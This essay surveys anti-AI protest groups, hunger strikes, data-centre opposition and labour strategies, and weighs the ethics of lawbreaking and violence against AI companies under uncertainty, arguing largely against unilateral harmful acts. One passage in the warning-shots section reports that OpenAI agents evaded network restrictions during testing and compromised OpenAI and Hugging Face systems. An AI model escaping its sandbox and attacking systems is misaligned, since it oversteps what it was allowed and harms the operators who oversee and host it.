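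Stop AI is a tiny group. About 20 people came to the press conference where Wynd Kaufmyn announced her jail sentence. In late 2025, San Francisco police warned that one member might be a violent threat to OpenAI. The group condemned violence, and its organisers say they have not seen him since.

Pull the Plug started in Britain, and one of its founders had helped found Extinction Rebellion, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* In autumn 2026 a few members walked into a London hotel dinner with a speaker from the chip maker Nvidia, unfurled a banner, and posted a video of it on Instagram. According to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *Pull the plug*, the group had about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry, and PauseAI had groups in 17 countries.

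### Two hunger strikes

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had chained OpenAI's front door that February, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He demanded that Dario Amodei meet him, acknowledge the danger to human existence and call for an end to AI development. Amodei did not respond. Gazetteer SF reported that Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

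The same month, Michael Trazzi, a former AI researcher, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office. A small, brief PauseAI protest had left him frustrated. He told Transformer that people pressure a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

A hunger strike harms only the striker, so it raises fewer moral problems than a blockade. But it works best on an opponent who would be blamed for the striker's death, such as a government holding the striker in prison. Most people would not blame a company in the same way for a man who starves outside its building. Reichstadter was also asking Anthropic for something that a company in a race can hardly give, since its rivals would have carried on.

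Trazzi later made an easier demand. His group, Stop the AI Race, asks the head of every major lab to promise to pause if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. According to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), the group's website points out that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when a journalist asked him about a collective pause. His answer suggests that at least one company might prefer a joint halt to a race, though it did not commit Google DeepMind to anything.

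### Marches and walkouts in 2026

| Date | Place | Organiser | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at its peak |
| March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 |
| July 11 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Between 200 and 400 |
| July 18 | 142 places in the United States | HumansFirst, which opposes the data-centre boom | Mostly a few dozen people in each |
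| October 20 | 50 American cities and campuses | Irreplaceable, which wants Congress to regulate AI | About two dozen outside OpenAI |
| November 21 | London | PauseAI UK | About 1,000 |
| December 5 | London | Pull the Plug and more than 30 partners | Hundreds |

Some of these numbers are rough. Financial Express counted about 400 marchers on July 11, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gave about half that. The figure of 1,000 for November comes from ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026), but Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* mentioned only "hundreds". The list of 142 places comes from the organisers, according to TVN24's *Amerykanie w ponad 140 miejscach protestowali przeciwko centrom danych*. If 40 people came to each, about 5,700 took part, which would probably make it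 the largest AI protest of the year.

The marches have grown quickly, since PauseAI's London protest in summer 2025 drew only a few dozen people. They are still tiny compared with the 1983 march against nuclear missiles in The Hague, which drew 550,000.

A few protesters broke the law. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours on August 10 before police arrested them.

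The marchers have achieved little so far. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic replied directly to the demand for a conditional pause. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for urgent regulation of AI, but he did so after an AI-enabled cyberattack on a government department, so the marchers can't claim much credit. Donald Trump said in the autumn that he wanted AI companies to "self-police".

### Google's staff and Project Maven

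In 2018, Google employees forced the company to change its policy on military AI within months. They had learned that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands signed a petition and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

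The revolt at Google did not stop the Pentagon from using AI. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google dropped its pledge about weapons in February 2025. But for several years the people who took part did not have to help with drone warfare, which mattered because some of them had what Dworkin calls an integrity-based objection.

Google also made it harder for its staff to repeat their success. In 2021 it signed a cloud-computing deal with the Israeli government, Project Nimbus, under a contract that bars it from withdrawing its services. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this restriction made employees' protests against the deal ineffective. Google fired dozens of staff in 2024 after sit-ins at its offices.

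Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI. Challengers tended to win quickly when the harm was visible, someone was clearly responsible, and an alternative was easy to adopt. In 2020, for example, British students got the government to drop an algorithm that had lowered their exam grades and use teachers' assessments instead. Challengers did badly when the harm lay in the future and their demand threatened an institution's main interests. The researchers put the Nimbus dispute in that group, along with the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They chose well-publicised cases, so their results can't be used to estimate success rates. But a campaign to stop superintelligence has all the disadvantages they describe.

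A company that refuses work can also lose it to a rival. In early 2026 Anthropic resisted American government pressure to allow wider military use of its models, and OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon instead, as RF-News' *London* noted.

Employees could avoid this problem by acting at every leading company at once, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did. A joint strike would put far more pressure on the companies than a letter. Mediafax's *Extincția este pe masă* reports that in September protesters in San Francisco asked staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to walk out. But employees may not keep this leverage, because AI systems already do a growing share of the research, and losing researchers does less harm to a company that needs fewer of them.

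### Fights over data centres

Opponents of data centres have won more than any other group. They delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to an analysis cited by Platformer (2026), and had 833 organised groups in 49 states. Engelfried (2026) reported in *The data center backlash that's uniting America* that New York passed a statewide moratorium in June. Weigel (2026) argues in *The year tech started losing* that by August the backlash had made politicians in both main parties more sceptical of AI.

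Many people who oppose data centres aren't trying to stop AI. Yglesias (2026), in *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real*, argues that they worry about local effects. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) interprets their opposition as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life. Both explanations are probably true of some opponents. HumansFirst co-founder Amy Kremer and some other organisers told reporters that they don't support moratoriums like New York's, according to Dawn's *Data centre protests held across US as backlash grows*. They want an open process, protection for water and health, and benefits such as union jobs.

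Local opposition to a data centre does little to slow the race if residents would accept it in the next county, because the developer can look for another site in a different state or abroad. If enough places refuse at once, finding a site takes longer and costs more, but only for companies that build in those places, so a moratorium in New York does not affect a laboratory in Beijing.

These campaigns could also help enforce a treaty that limits AI training, by pressing for disclosure of data centres. Inspectors for any such treaty will need to know where the chips are, but developers often ask local officials to sign secrecy agreements. Pi and colleagues found that such agreements prevented elected representatives in Peculiar, Missouri, from telling residents about a planned data centre. A law requiring developers to publish the size and power use of each site would satisfy many neighbours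 and make cheating on a treaty harder.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

PauseAI and Irreplaceable hope to persuade and organise enough voters to force politicians to restrain the industry. Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argued in September 2025 that advanced AI is a bad subject for a popular movement, even for people who take the danger seriously.

He argues that movements need a stable demand, while useful AI policy keeps changing. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union held together very different people because it had a single demand. An AI campaign that had formed around stopping at the level of GPT-4, or around a limit of 10²⁵ calculations per training run, would now have an unworkable goal, and its leaders could not easily change it because supporters often see a new goal as a betrayal.

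Supporters also can't see whether they are winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the chance of extinction. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the counts to decide when to switch from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht points out that an apparent victory could even be harmful, for example if a company stopped releasing its best models and used them only in-house.

He expects that without a fixed goal or a measure of success, the movement will drift towards concerns that already motivate people, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of large companies. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

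Leicht also fears that building a protest movement could weaken the support that already exists. In July 2025, 99 American senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so because public opposition looked genuine. If wealthy donors pay to build a movement, its critics can dismiss all such opposition as manufactured. Protesters' mistakes would also damage the experts who advise governments, particularly if the same donors fund both. Leicht would rather see separate groups speak for young people, artists or workers on their own issues.

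Some of this has happened. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) reported that the December march in London was about pollution, copyright, lost jobs and disinformation as well as catastrophe. Eastman's *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026) made the accusation that Leicht had predicted. Critics can point to Pull the Plug's anonymous funder, or to ControlAI, a British nonprofit that pays video creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million.

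Leicht's point about changing demands is weaker, because marchers can call for a treaty without choosing its technical limits. The Montreal Protocol let governments tighten their controls as the science developed, and a treaty on AI could do the same. Almost every large movement has also had organisers and donors, so money alone doesn't make public support fake, though secret money is hard to defend. Leicht told one critic that he doesn't object to the public taking part, only to strategically "building and incubating" its involvement.

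Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that climate groups with very different methods stay united because they all want to limit warming. Opponents of AI have not agreed on a similar shared goal. PauseAI's American branch tries to work around this by welcoming people with any worry about AI, as long as they support its proposals. That seems sensible, but it may still take too long to stop a race. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, but that campaign took 20 years to win its first major victory.

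### Warning shots

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred summarise an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that it might be better to let AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. The argument is that people are unlikely to support a ban until they have seen AI do serious harm, and that safety work, by preventing small accidents, may keep the public complacent until a very large one.

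The idea resembles an argument by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne in *AI Safety*. In their example, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher, so the fall would kill her instead of breaking a few bones. Likewise, if AI is certain to fail at some point, and safety work means it will be more powerful when it first fails, then safety work makes that failure worse.

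The argument assumes that failure is certain and that nobody can use the extra time to limit the harm. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures always rely on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing harm takes much more precision than causing it. This is a good reason to doubt that safety work will ever be perfect, but a weak case for doing less of it, particularly since they define a failure as an event that directly kills 10,000 people or more.

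Whether it is wrong to use an accident politically depends on how the accident came about. Campaigners who tried to prevent a disaster do not wrong anyone by later citing it in support of a ban, as people did after the Castle Bravo nuclear test. But an engineer who leaves a fault unfixed because the resulting deaths will be useful treats the victims as tools. Sterri and Skjelbred think that deliberately relying on accidents is closer to terrorism than relying on job losses is. They add that people who did nothing to prevent an accident would not be credible if they complained about it.

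The strategy could easily fail even if it were permissible. A company can describe a small accident as a glitch it has fixed, and a huge one may come too late. There may also be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is too powerful to control.

PauseAI gained volunteers faster after two events in 2026, but neither event produced a ban. In July, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal testing and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups then doubled to about 100 a week. Later, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and 681 people signed up that week. The earlier incident may have made them readier to listen, but the insider's warning seems to have recruited far more people than the accident did, without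 anyone being harmed.

### Anger over lost jobs

Sterri and Skjelbred, of the University of Oslo, would rather rely on the political reaction to unemployment. If AI replaces workers quickly in many countries, they expect unions to demand a worldwide ban on the most advanced AI research, with support from small businesses that fear ruin. Workers would want the ban to protect their jobs, but it would also reduce the risk of extinction. Companies can't dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch, and unions have far more members than groups that worry about superintelligence.

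The plan depends on rapid job losses. If the losses are slow, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a universal basic income. Some activists would provoke the backlash while others organised the workers. Sterri and Skjelbred wonder whether this could work without becoming publicly known.

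They admit that the strategy is ethically dubious. They defend it on the grounds that it is normally acceptable for businesses to replace workers with machines, largely because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run. But activists who speed up automation to get the technology banned mean to stop it before most of those benefits arrive, so workers would suffer the usual losses without the gains that are supposed to justify them. Opposing unemployment relief is worse, since it keeps people in hardship so that they will stay angry. Unions would also be unlikely to trust allies who had lobbied against their members' benefits.

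Activists can work with unions without any of this. National Nurses United is already listed as a partner in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation.

Workers might not insist on a ban. Hollywood writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, but these did not limit research. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves expect companies to keep developing dangerous systems if governments restrict only their use.

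The backlash might also come too late. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will stop funding AI companies unless they sell products that automate work, so mass job losses should come before the most dangerous systems. But AI companies are automating their own research early, so they could build a dangerous system while most office workers still have jobs.

### What could bind a rival?

| Action | Where the work could go | What it could add to an agreement |
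|---|---|---|
| Blocking a data centre | Another county or country | Public records of where the chips are |
| Staff refusing a project | A rival company | Inside information about risks and cheating |
| A conditional promise to pause | Nowhere, if every lab keeps it | Evidence that companies would accept a joint halt |
| A mass movement in one country | Another country | A government that wants a treaty |

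A promise to pause if competitors do suits competition between companies well, because no company has to stop first. But each company needs credible evidence that the others have paused, and companies can't inspect each other's computers. A joint decision to hold back products might also break competition law. A government would therefore have to permit the pause and check it.

Competition between countries is harder to stop. Suppose a movement, an accident or mass unemployment convinces the American government that it would lose 100 points from a catastrophe in the two-country model of a race, while China still puts its own loss at 20. China would keep racing, and America would then race too. But even China would do better if both held back than if both raced. A worried government therefore has good reason to offer a treaty with inspections and penalties, and its rival has some reason to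 accept.

The protests most likely to help are those that ask a government to seek an international treaty to halt AI development. Stop the AI Race, for example, wants a halt that includes China. Time has argued that a lack of public support would threaten America's bid for dominance in AI, so American officials may still say that protesters are helping China. That objection is much stronger against a demand that America stop alone.

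### Protest in China

Public protests in China sometimes succeed. In 2013 the city of Jiangmen cancelled a uranium-processing plant after hundreds of people marched against it. Three years later Lianyungang suspended plans for a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant because of similar protests. In November 2022 demonstrations against Covid restrictions spread to many cities, and the government dropped most of the rules within weeks, though the virus was already getting out of control.

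But the authorities rarely let local protests grow into a national movement. In a 2013 study, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together to act. The only legal trade unions belong to a federation under Communist Party control, so the worldwide labour movement that Sterri and Skjelbred hope for would have no independent Chinese unions. Local victories can also move the danger elsewhere. After people in Xiamen marched against a chemical plant in 2007, its owners built it in nearby Zhangzhou, where it exploded in 2013 and again in 2015.

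In China, scientists may be able to do some of what protesters do elsewhere. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and jointly called for limits on AI, including a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Western doctors and scientists had similar access to Gorbachev in the 1980s. The Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to fear a technology that could escape its control, and Jedlička notes that its control over the economy would help it restrain AI if it chose to.

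None of this would let Chinese citizens hold their government to a promise, any more than Soviet citizens could stop theirs from breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. A Chinese engineer who discovered a secret training run would have no free newspaper to tell, so a treaty with China would have to rely on foreign inspectors.

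## How should uncertainty about the danger and the results affect the decision?

Nobody knows how likely advanced AI is to kill everyone, or whether a march in London makes a treaty between America and China more or less likely. People considering breaking the law, or something worse, have to decide without knowing either. Some argue that this ignorance hardly matters because the stakes are so high.

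### If everyone may die

The argument is that a technology may kill everyone, that nothing a campaigner could do would be as bad, and that any act with some chance of preventing those deaths is therefore justified.

Some people who don't fear AI argue that anyone who truly expected it to cause extinction would use violence. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026) collected posts making this argument and claiming that campaigners who condemned violence must be cowards or frauds. Others worry that someone will take the argument seriously. A comment quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) warned that arguments about such high stakes "can be misinterpreted as justification for extreme action".

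Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, has said that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones". In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which won't work however certain the parents are of the diagnosis. The comparison makes the case against violence look simpler than it is, because killing puppies has no chance of curing cancer, while an attack on a company might conceivably slow it down. But an attack might also make the catastrophe more likely.

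In an example with invented numbers, an act has a 5% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point and a 20% chance of causing a backlash that raises the risk by half a point.

| Result | Chance | Change in risk (points) | Chance × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act works | 5% | −1 | −0.05 |
| It causes a backlash | 20% | +0.5 | +0.10 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected change | | | +0.05 |

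Because this act raises the risk, larger stakes make it worse. With eight billion people alive, a rise of 0.05 percentage points means four million more deaths on average. Someone who also cares about future generations, and thinks they will contain a hundred times as many people, should add 400 million lives to the expected loss.

If the chance of a backlash is only 5%, the expected change is instead −0.05 + 0.025 = −0.025 percentage points, which saves two million lives on average. The act breaks even when the chance of a backlash is 10%, and nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to know whether it is above or below 10%. Even Wasow's estimate of how the 1968 riots affected votes was very rough, and votes are far easier to count than changes in the risk of extinction.

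A person who puts the chance of extinction at 99% still has something to lose, even if she feels otherwise. A backlash could lower her estimated chance of survival by at most one percentage point. But if most of that remaining chance depends on a treaty, an act that halves the chance of a treaty would remove about half of the hope the treaty offers. She would need a good reason to expect the act to improve the chance of survival by more in some other way.

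Counting future generations doesn't always make the stakes as large as people assume. Harris, in *Summary*, describes a challenge by the philosopher David Thorstad, whose simplest model assumes that humanity faces the same risk every century. If that risk is 20%, humanity survives another four centuries on average, so preventing one catastrophe doesn't secure a vast future. People who fear AI can answer that the risk will fall sharply once humanity gets past this danger, which may be true but is a further assumption.

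### Doubt about the danger itself

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in a book that superintelligence would kill everyone. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven and said the risk depends on three open questions. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an essay about their institute, notes that the institute's leaders put the chance of disaster above 90%, while others who had studied the problem for years gave much lower figures. The essay takes this disagreement as a sign that the field doesn't yet understand the problem.

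A danger can be serious even when it is uncertain. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% or close to zero should treat it as about 10%, which is still terrifying. But doubt does affect which acts are worth doing, because an act can prevent a catastrophe only if the danger is real, while the people it hurts suffer either way. Germany may have given too little weight to the harm from burning coal when it closed its nuclear reactors before its coal plants.

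### The unilateralist's curse

A campaigner who weighs all this carefully may still get it wrong, and others are deciding too. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why that matters.

Suppose an act would do more harm than good, and 20 groups could each carry it out alone. Each group has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the act to be good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 groups, that chance is more than 99%.

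This can happen even if every group cares only about the common good and their average judgement is excellent, because the most optimistic group can act without anyone else's agreement. In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few would do little harm, imported about a dozen, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

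The 64% figure assumes that the groups make mistakes independently, but real campaigners read the same essays and talk to each other. If all 20 groups shared a single judgement, the chance that any of them acted would be only 5%, but then all 20 would act at once. But individuals can also act alone, so a movement may contain thousands of potential unilateralists. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's online forum, none of which explicitly called for violence, according to a statement from the group that Fortune reported. If he carried out the attack, PauseAI's other members had no chance to overrule him.

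The unilateralist's curse also applies to the people who build a technology. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that institutions often protect society from it. A chemist can send a doubtful new drug forward because later trials will probably catch any side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI involves all three. If 20 companies each judge whether a powerful model is safe to build, the most optimistic one will build it. Some people who fear AI have suggested that the first company with a safe and very powerful system should use it to shut down everyone else's, which would leave the decision to the most confident company.

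### Ways to lift the curse

The groups could share their evidence before anyone acts. This is easy for people planning a march, but saboteurs can't safely consult anyone who might object. People may also still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

Someone who can't consult the others can still allow for what they probably think. If nobody else has acted, perhaps they all judged the act harmful, so she should doubt her own view. But if everyone reasons like this, nobody will act, and their inaction will no longer reveal what they think. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* solves this puzzle for 15 people who each have a 75% chance of judging an act correctly, when the act is as likely to be good as bad. A person who favours the act should go ahead only about 15% of the time. The same model gives these results when the act is in fact harmful:

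| How the 15 people decide | Chance that the harmful act happens |
|---|---|
| Each acts on her own judgement | 99% |
| Each allows for the others' inaction | 43% |
| They hold a majority vote | 2% |

Voting does best by a long way. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people follow the law or a vote even when they remain sure that they are right. People can also create a procedure where none exists. In 1974 American biologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They resumed under guidelines set the next year at a conference at Asilomar, California.

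It matters who votes, because a vote limited to people able and willing to wreck a laboratory would leave out its staff, its neighbours and patients who might need its vaccines. Bostrom and colleagues say there is a moral case for including everyone an act affects, though they don't settle the question.

Institutions can suffer from the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If 20 governments must all approve a good treaty, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails 64% of the time. So the curse is a stronger argument for majority decisions than for institutions in which any member has a veto.

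### Dissenters who were right

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have done a great deal of good. It mentions Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case, that of Daniel Ellsberg, who gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most officials with access presumably thought he shouldn't, so he would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result.

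They reply that history may remember the dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong. They also suggest that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg, and Tubman too, since the people she led to freedom wanted to go. They grant that where the pressure to conform is already too strong, the curse may do some good by encouraging people to act.

Ellsberg also let the public examine the papers, and Americans who read them could still decide that he was wrong about the war. A reader of the essay proposed the rule "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", and a leak like his comes close to following it. An engineer who leaks a reactor's failed safety test also helps other people decide. But some information is dangerous in itself, such as a recipe for a deadly virus, and publishing it may leave other people no chance to decide. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine,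 explained how a hydrogen bomb works because its staff thought nuclear secrecy was bad for democracy. If they were wrong, they could not take the information back.

### Rights and disasters

So far the argument has been about results, but Nozick held that rights are "side constraints", or limits on what people may do in pursuit of any goal. On this view, nobody may kill an innocent person even to prevent five murders.

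Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, ask why it is wrong to commit one murder to prevent five if murder is so terrible. They also doubt that anyone would respect the constraint if everyone would die otherwise. Nozick himself left open whether rights must give way to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror".

Many philosophers take a middle position, that rights hold in ordinary cases but give way once enough is at stake. Michael Walzer's idea of a "supreme emergency", from *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), is a well-known example. He thought Britain could justify bombing German cities, and so killing civilians, while a Nazi victory looked close and Britain had no other effective way to fight back. He thought the bombing was no longer justifiable once the Allies could win without it.

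One familiar problem is where to set the threshold. If it is 1,000 lives, a person may kill to save 1,000 people but not 999, which seems arbitrary. Extinction raises a worse problem, which is how to count small chances. If remote chances count in full, almost any act against extinction passes the threshold, and the threshold no longer protects people from anyone who fears a big enough disaster. It makes more sense to require, as Walzer did, that the disaster be close and that no other course could prevent it. The act should also be likely to work, and few real acts against a technology would meet all three conditions.

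### Distrusting one's own reasons

Consequentialists can defend firm moral rules too. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander asks why nobody should assassinate a bad elected leader, even to save thousands of lives. One reason is that the assassin is probably wrong about the results. Another is that every leader has some armed opponent who feels equally sure. Far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than actually are, so the rule protects everyone only if even the people who really are brilliant forecasters obey it.

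Alexander finds it hard to say exactly which acts such rules forbid. "Act as you would want everyone to act" would require Ukraine to disband its army. "Don't be the first to break a norm that generally works" is better, but he admits that people eager to break a norm will take any violation as proof that it has collapsed. For example, someone might claim that the norm against attacking executives has collapsed because one man has been accused of trying to attack one.

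Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) defends such rules with a claim about evolution. He thinks humans evolved to believe sincerely that they would use power better than the current rulers, and to abuse it once they had it. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". So a person's feeling that a murder would benefit everyone is weak evidence that it would.

Someone's conviction that they would be justified in killing is weak evidence that they would be, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people consider killing for a good cause, and only one of them would be justified. She correctly believes that she would be, and 2% of the others wrongly believe the same about themselves. That makes about 21 convinced people, of whom one is right, so a convinced person has roughly a 5% chance of being justified.

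Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions*, written the same month, adds that some acts go wrong in ways their planners never considered. Taking these warnings into account and recalculating isn't enough, because the same unreliable mind does the second calculation.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that such rules have no exceptions. In 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water, a material for Germany's nuclear research, and 18 people died. He writes that he can't say a word against it, although Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway. But the saboteurs were fighting an occupying army and had approval from London, so even this exception wasn't a private decision. It also shows the risk of acting under uncertainty, since the 18 people were probably killed to prevent a danger that didn't exist.

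Self-deception can also favour doing nothing. A well-paid engineer may easily convince herself that her work is safe, and her neighbour may assume that someone else will protest. The possibility of self-deception is a good reason not to hurt people on one's own authority, but it does little to justify not protesting at all.

### People who judge the risk differently

Other people's disagreement is evidence that a campaigner may be mistaken, and it matters morally even if she is right. Suppose the people in a valley disagree about whether a dam will burst. A woman who is sure it will burst may warn her neighbours, publish her measurements and camp outside the owner's office. But if she opens the floodgates and ruins the farms downstream, she has decided for everyone, including people who studied the same measurements and chose to stay.

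A consequentialist can reply that having a say is worth little to a family that drowns. This is persuasive if water is already coming over the dam, but much less so if the engineers are still arguing about cracks. The owner also fails to treat the neighbours as equals if he keeps filling the reservoir over their objections. The same complaint can be made against AI companies, but it doesn't entitle any one of their opponents to decide alone.

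### Acts that leave room for mistakes

Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on what might happen. One sensible response is to look for acts that seem tolerable whether the danger is large or small. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 50% and someone who puts it at 0.1% could probably both accept a march for independent safety tests.

| Act | Open? | Reversible? | Harm to others | Can others correct it? |
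|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised march | Yes | Mostly | Low | Yes |
| Short blockade | Yes | Mostly | Usually low | Yes, police can clear it |
| Anonymous leak of safety files | The files are, the leaker isn't | No | Depends on the contents | People can check the files |
| Sabotage | Usually not | Sometimes | Hard to predict | Rarely in time |
| Killing | Usually not | No | Extreme | No |
| Seizing the government | Not while people plan it | Rarely | Often severe | Only if the new rulers allow it |

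People who act openly hear objections and can learn where they are wrong. They can make this easier by saying in advance what evidence would change their minds, such as the results of a particular reactor test. Naming such evidence is harder for a group like Stop AI, which demands a permanent ban, than for one that wants a pause. Leicht warns that supporters may see a new goal as a betrayal, so a movement that wants to stay open to correction has to tell its members early that its demands may change.

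Reversible acts are valuable because people can learn something before they commit themselves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reactor has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Running a dangerous reactor would mean a loss of 500 points, and closing a safe one for good would mean a loss of 100. Pausing the reactor for a year to inspect it would mean a loss of 5. The expected loss is 50 from running the reactor and 90 from closing it. If the inspection reliably shows whether the reactor is dangerous, the expected loss from pausing is only 5. If the inspection reveals nothing, the pause adds 5 to the expected loss from whichever choice follows. So the case for pausing a technology depends partly on whether anyone will use the time to find out how dangerous it is.

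A pause is never completely reversible. Resuming research doesn't bring back patients who died waiting for a cure, and a careful company that stops may permanently lose its lead to a careless one. But extinction is far more final, so if pausing and continuing are equally likely to be mistakes, there is still more reason to pause.

In a 2000 paper, the philosopher James Lenman argued that nobody can know the long-run consequences of even a trivial act. A march might lose a treaty its deciding vote by annoying a senator, but so might staying at home, if the senator concludes that nobody cares. Unforeseeable effects are no reason to prefer one act to another, so it makes sense to give more weight to foreseeable harm and to people's chances of noticing a mistake. Although nobody can undo a killing, organisers can cancel their next march if they find that marching is losing them support.
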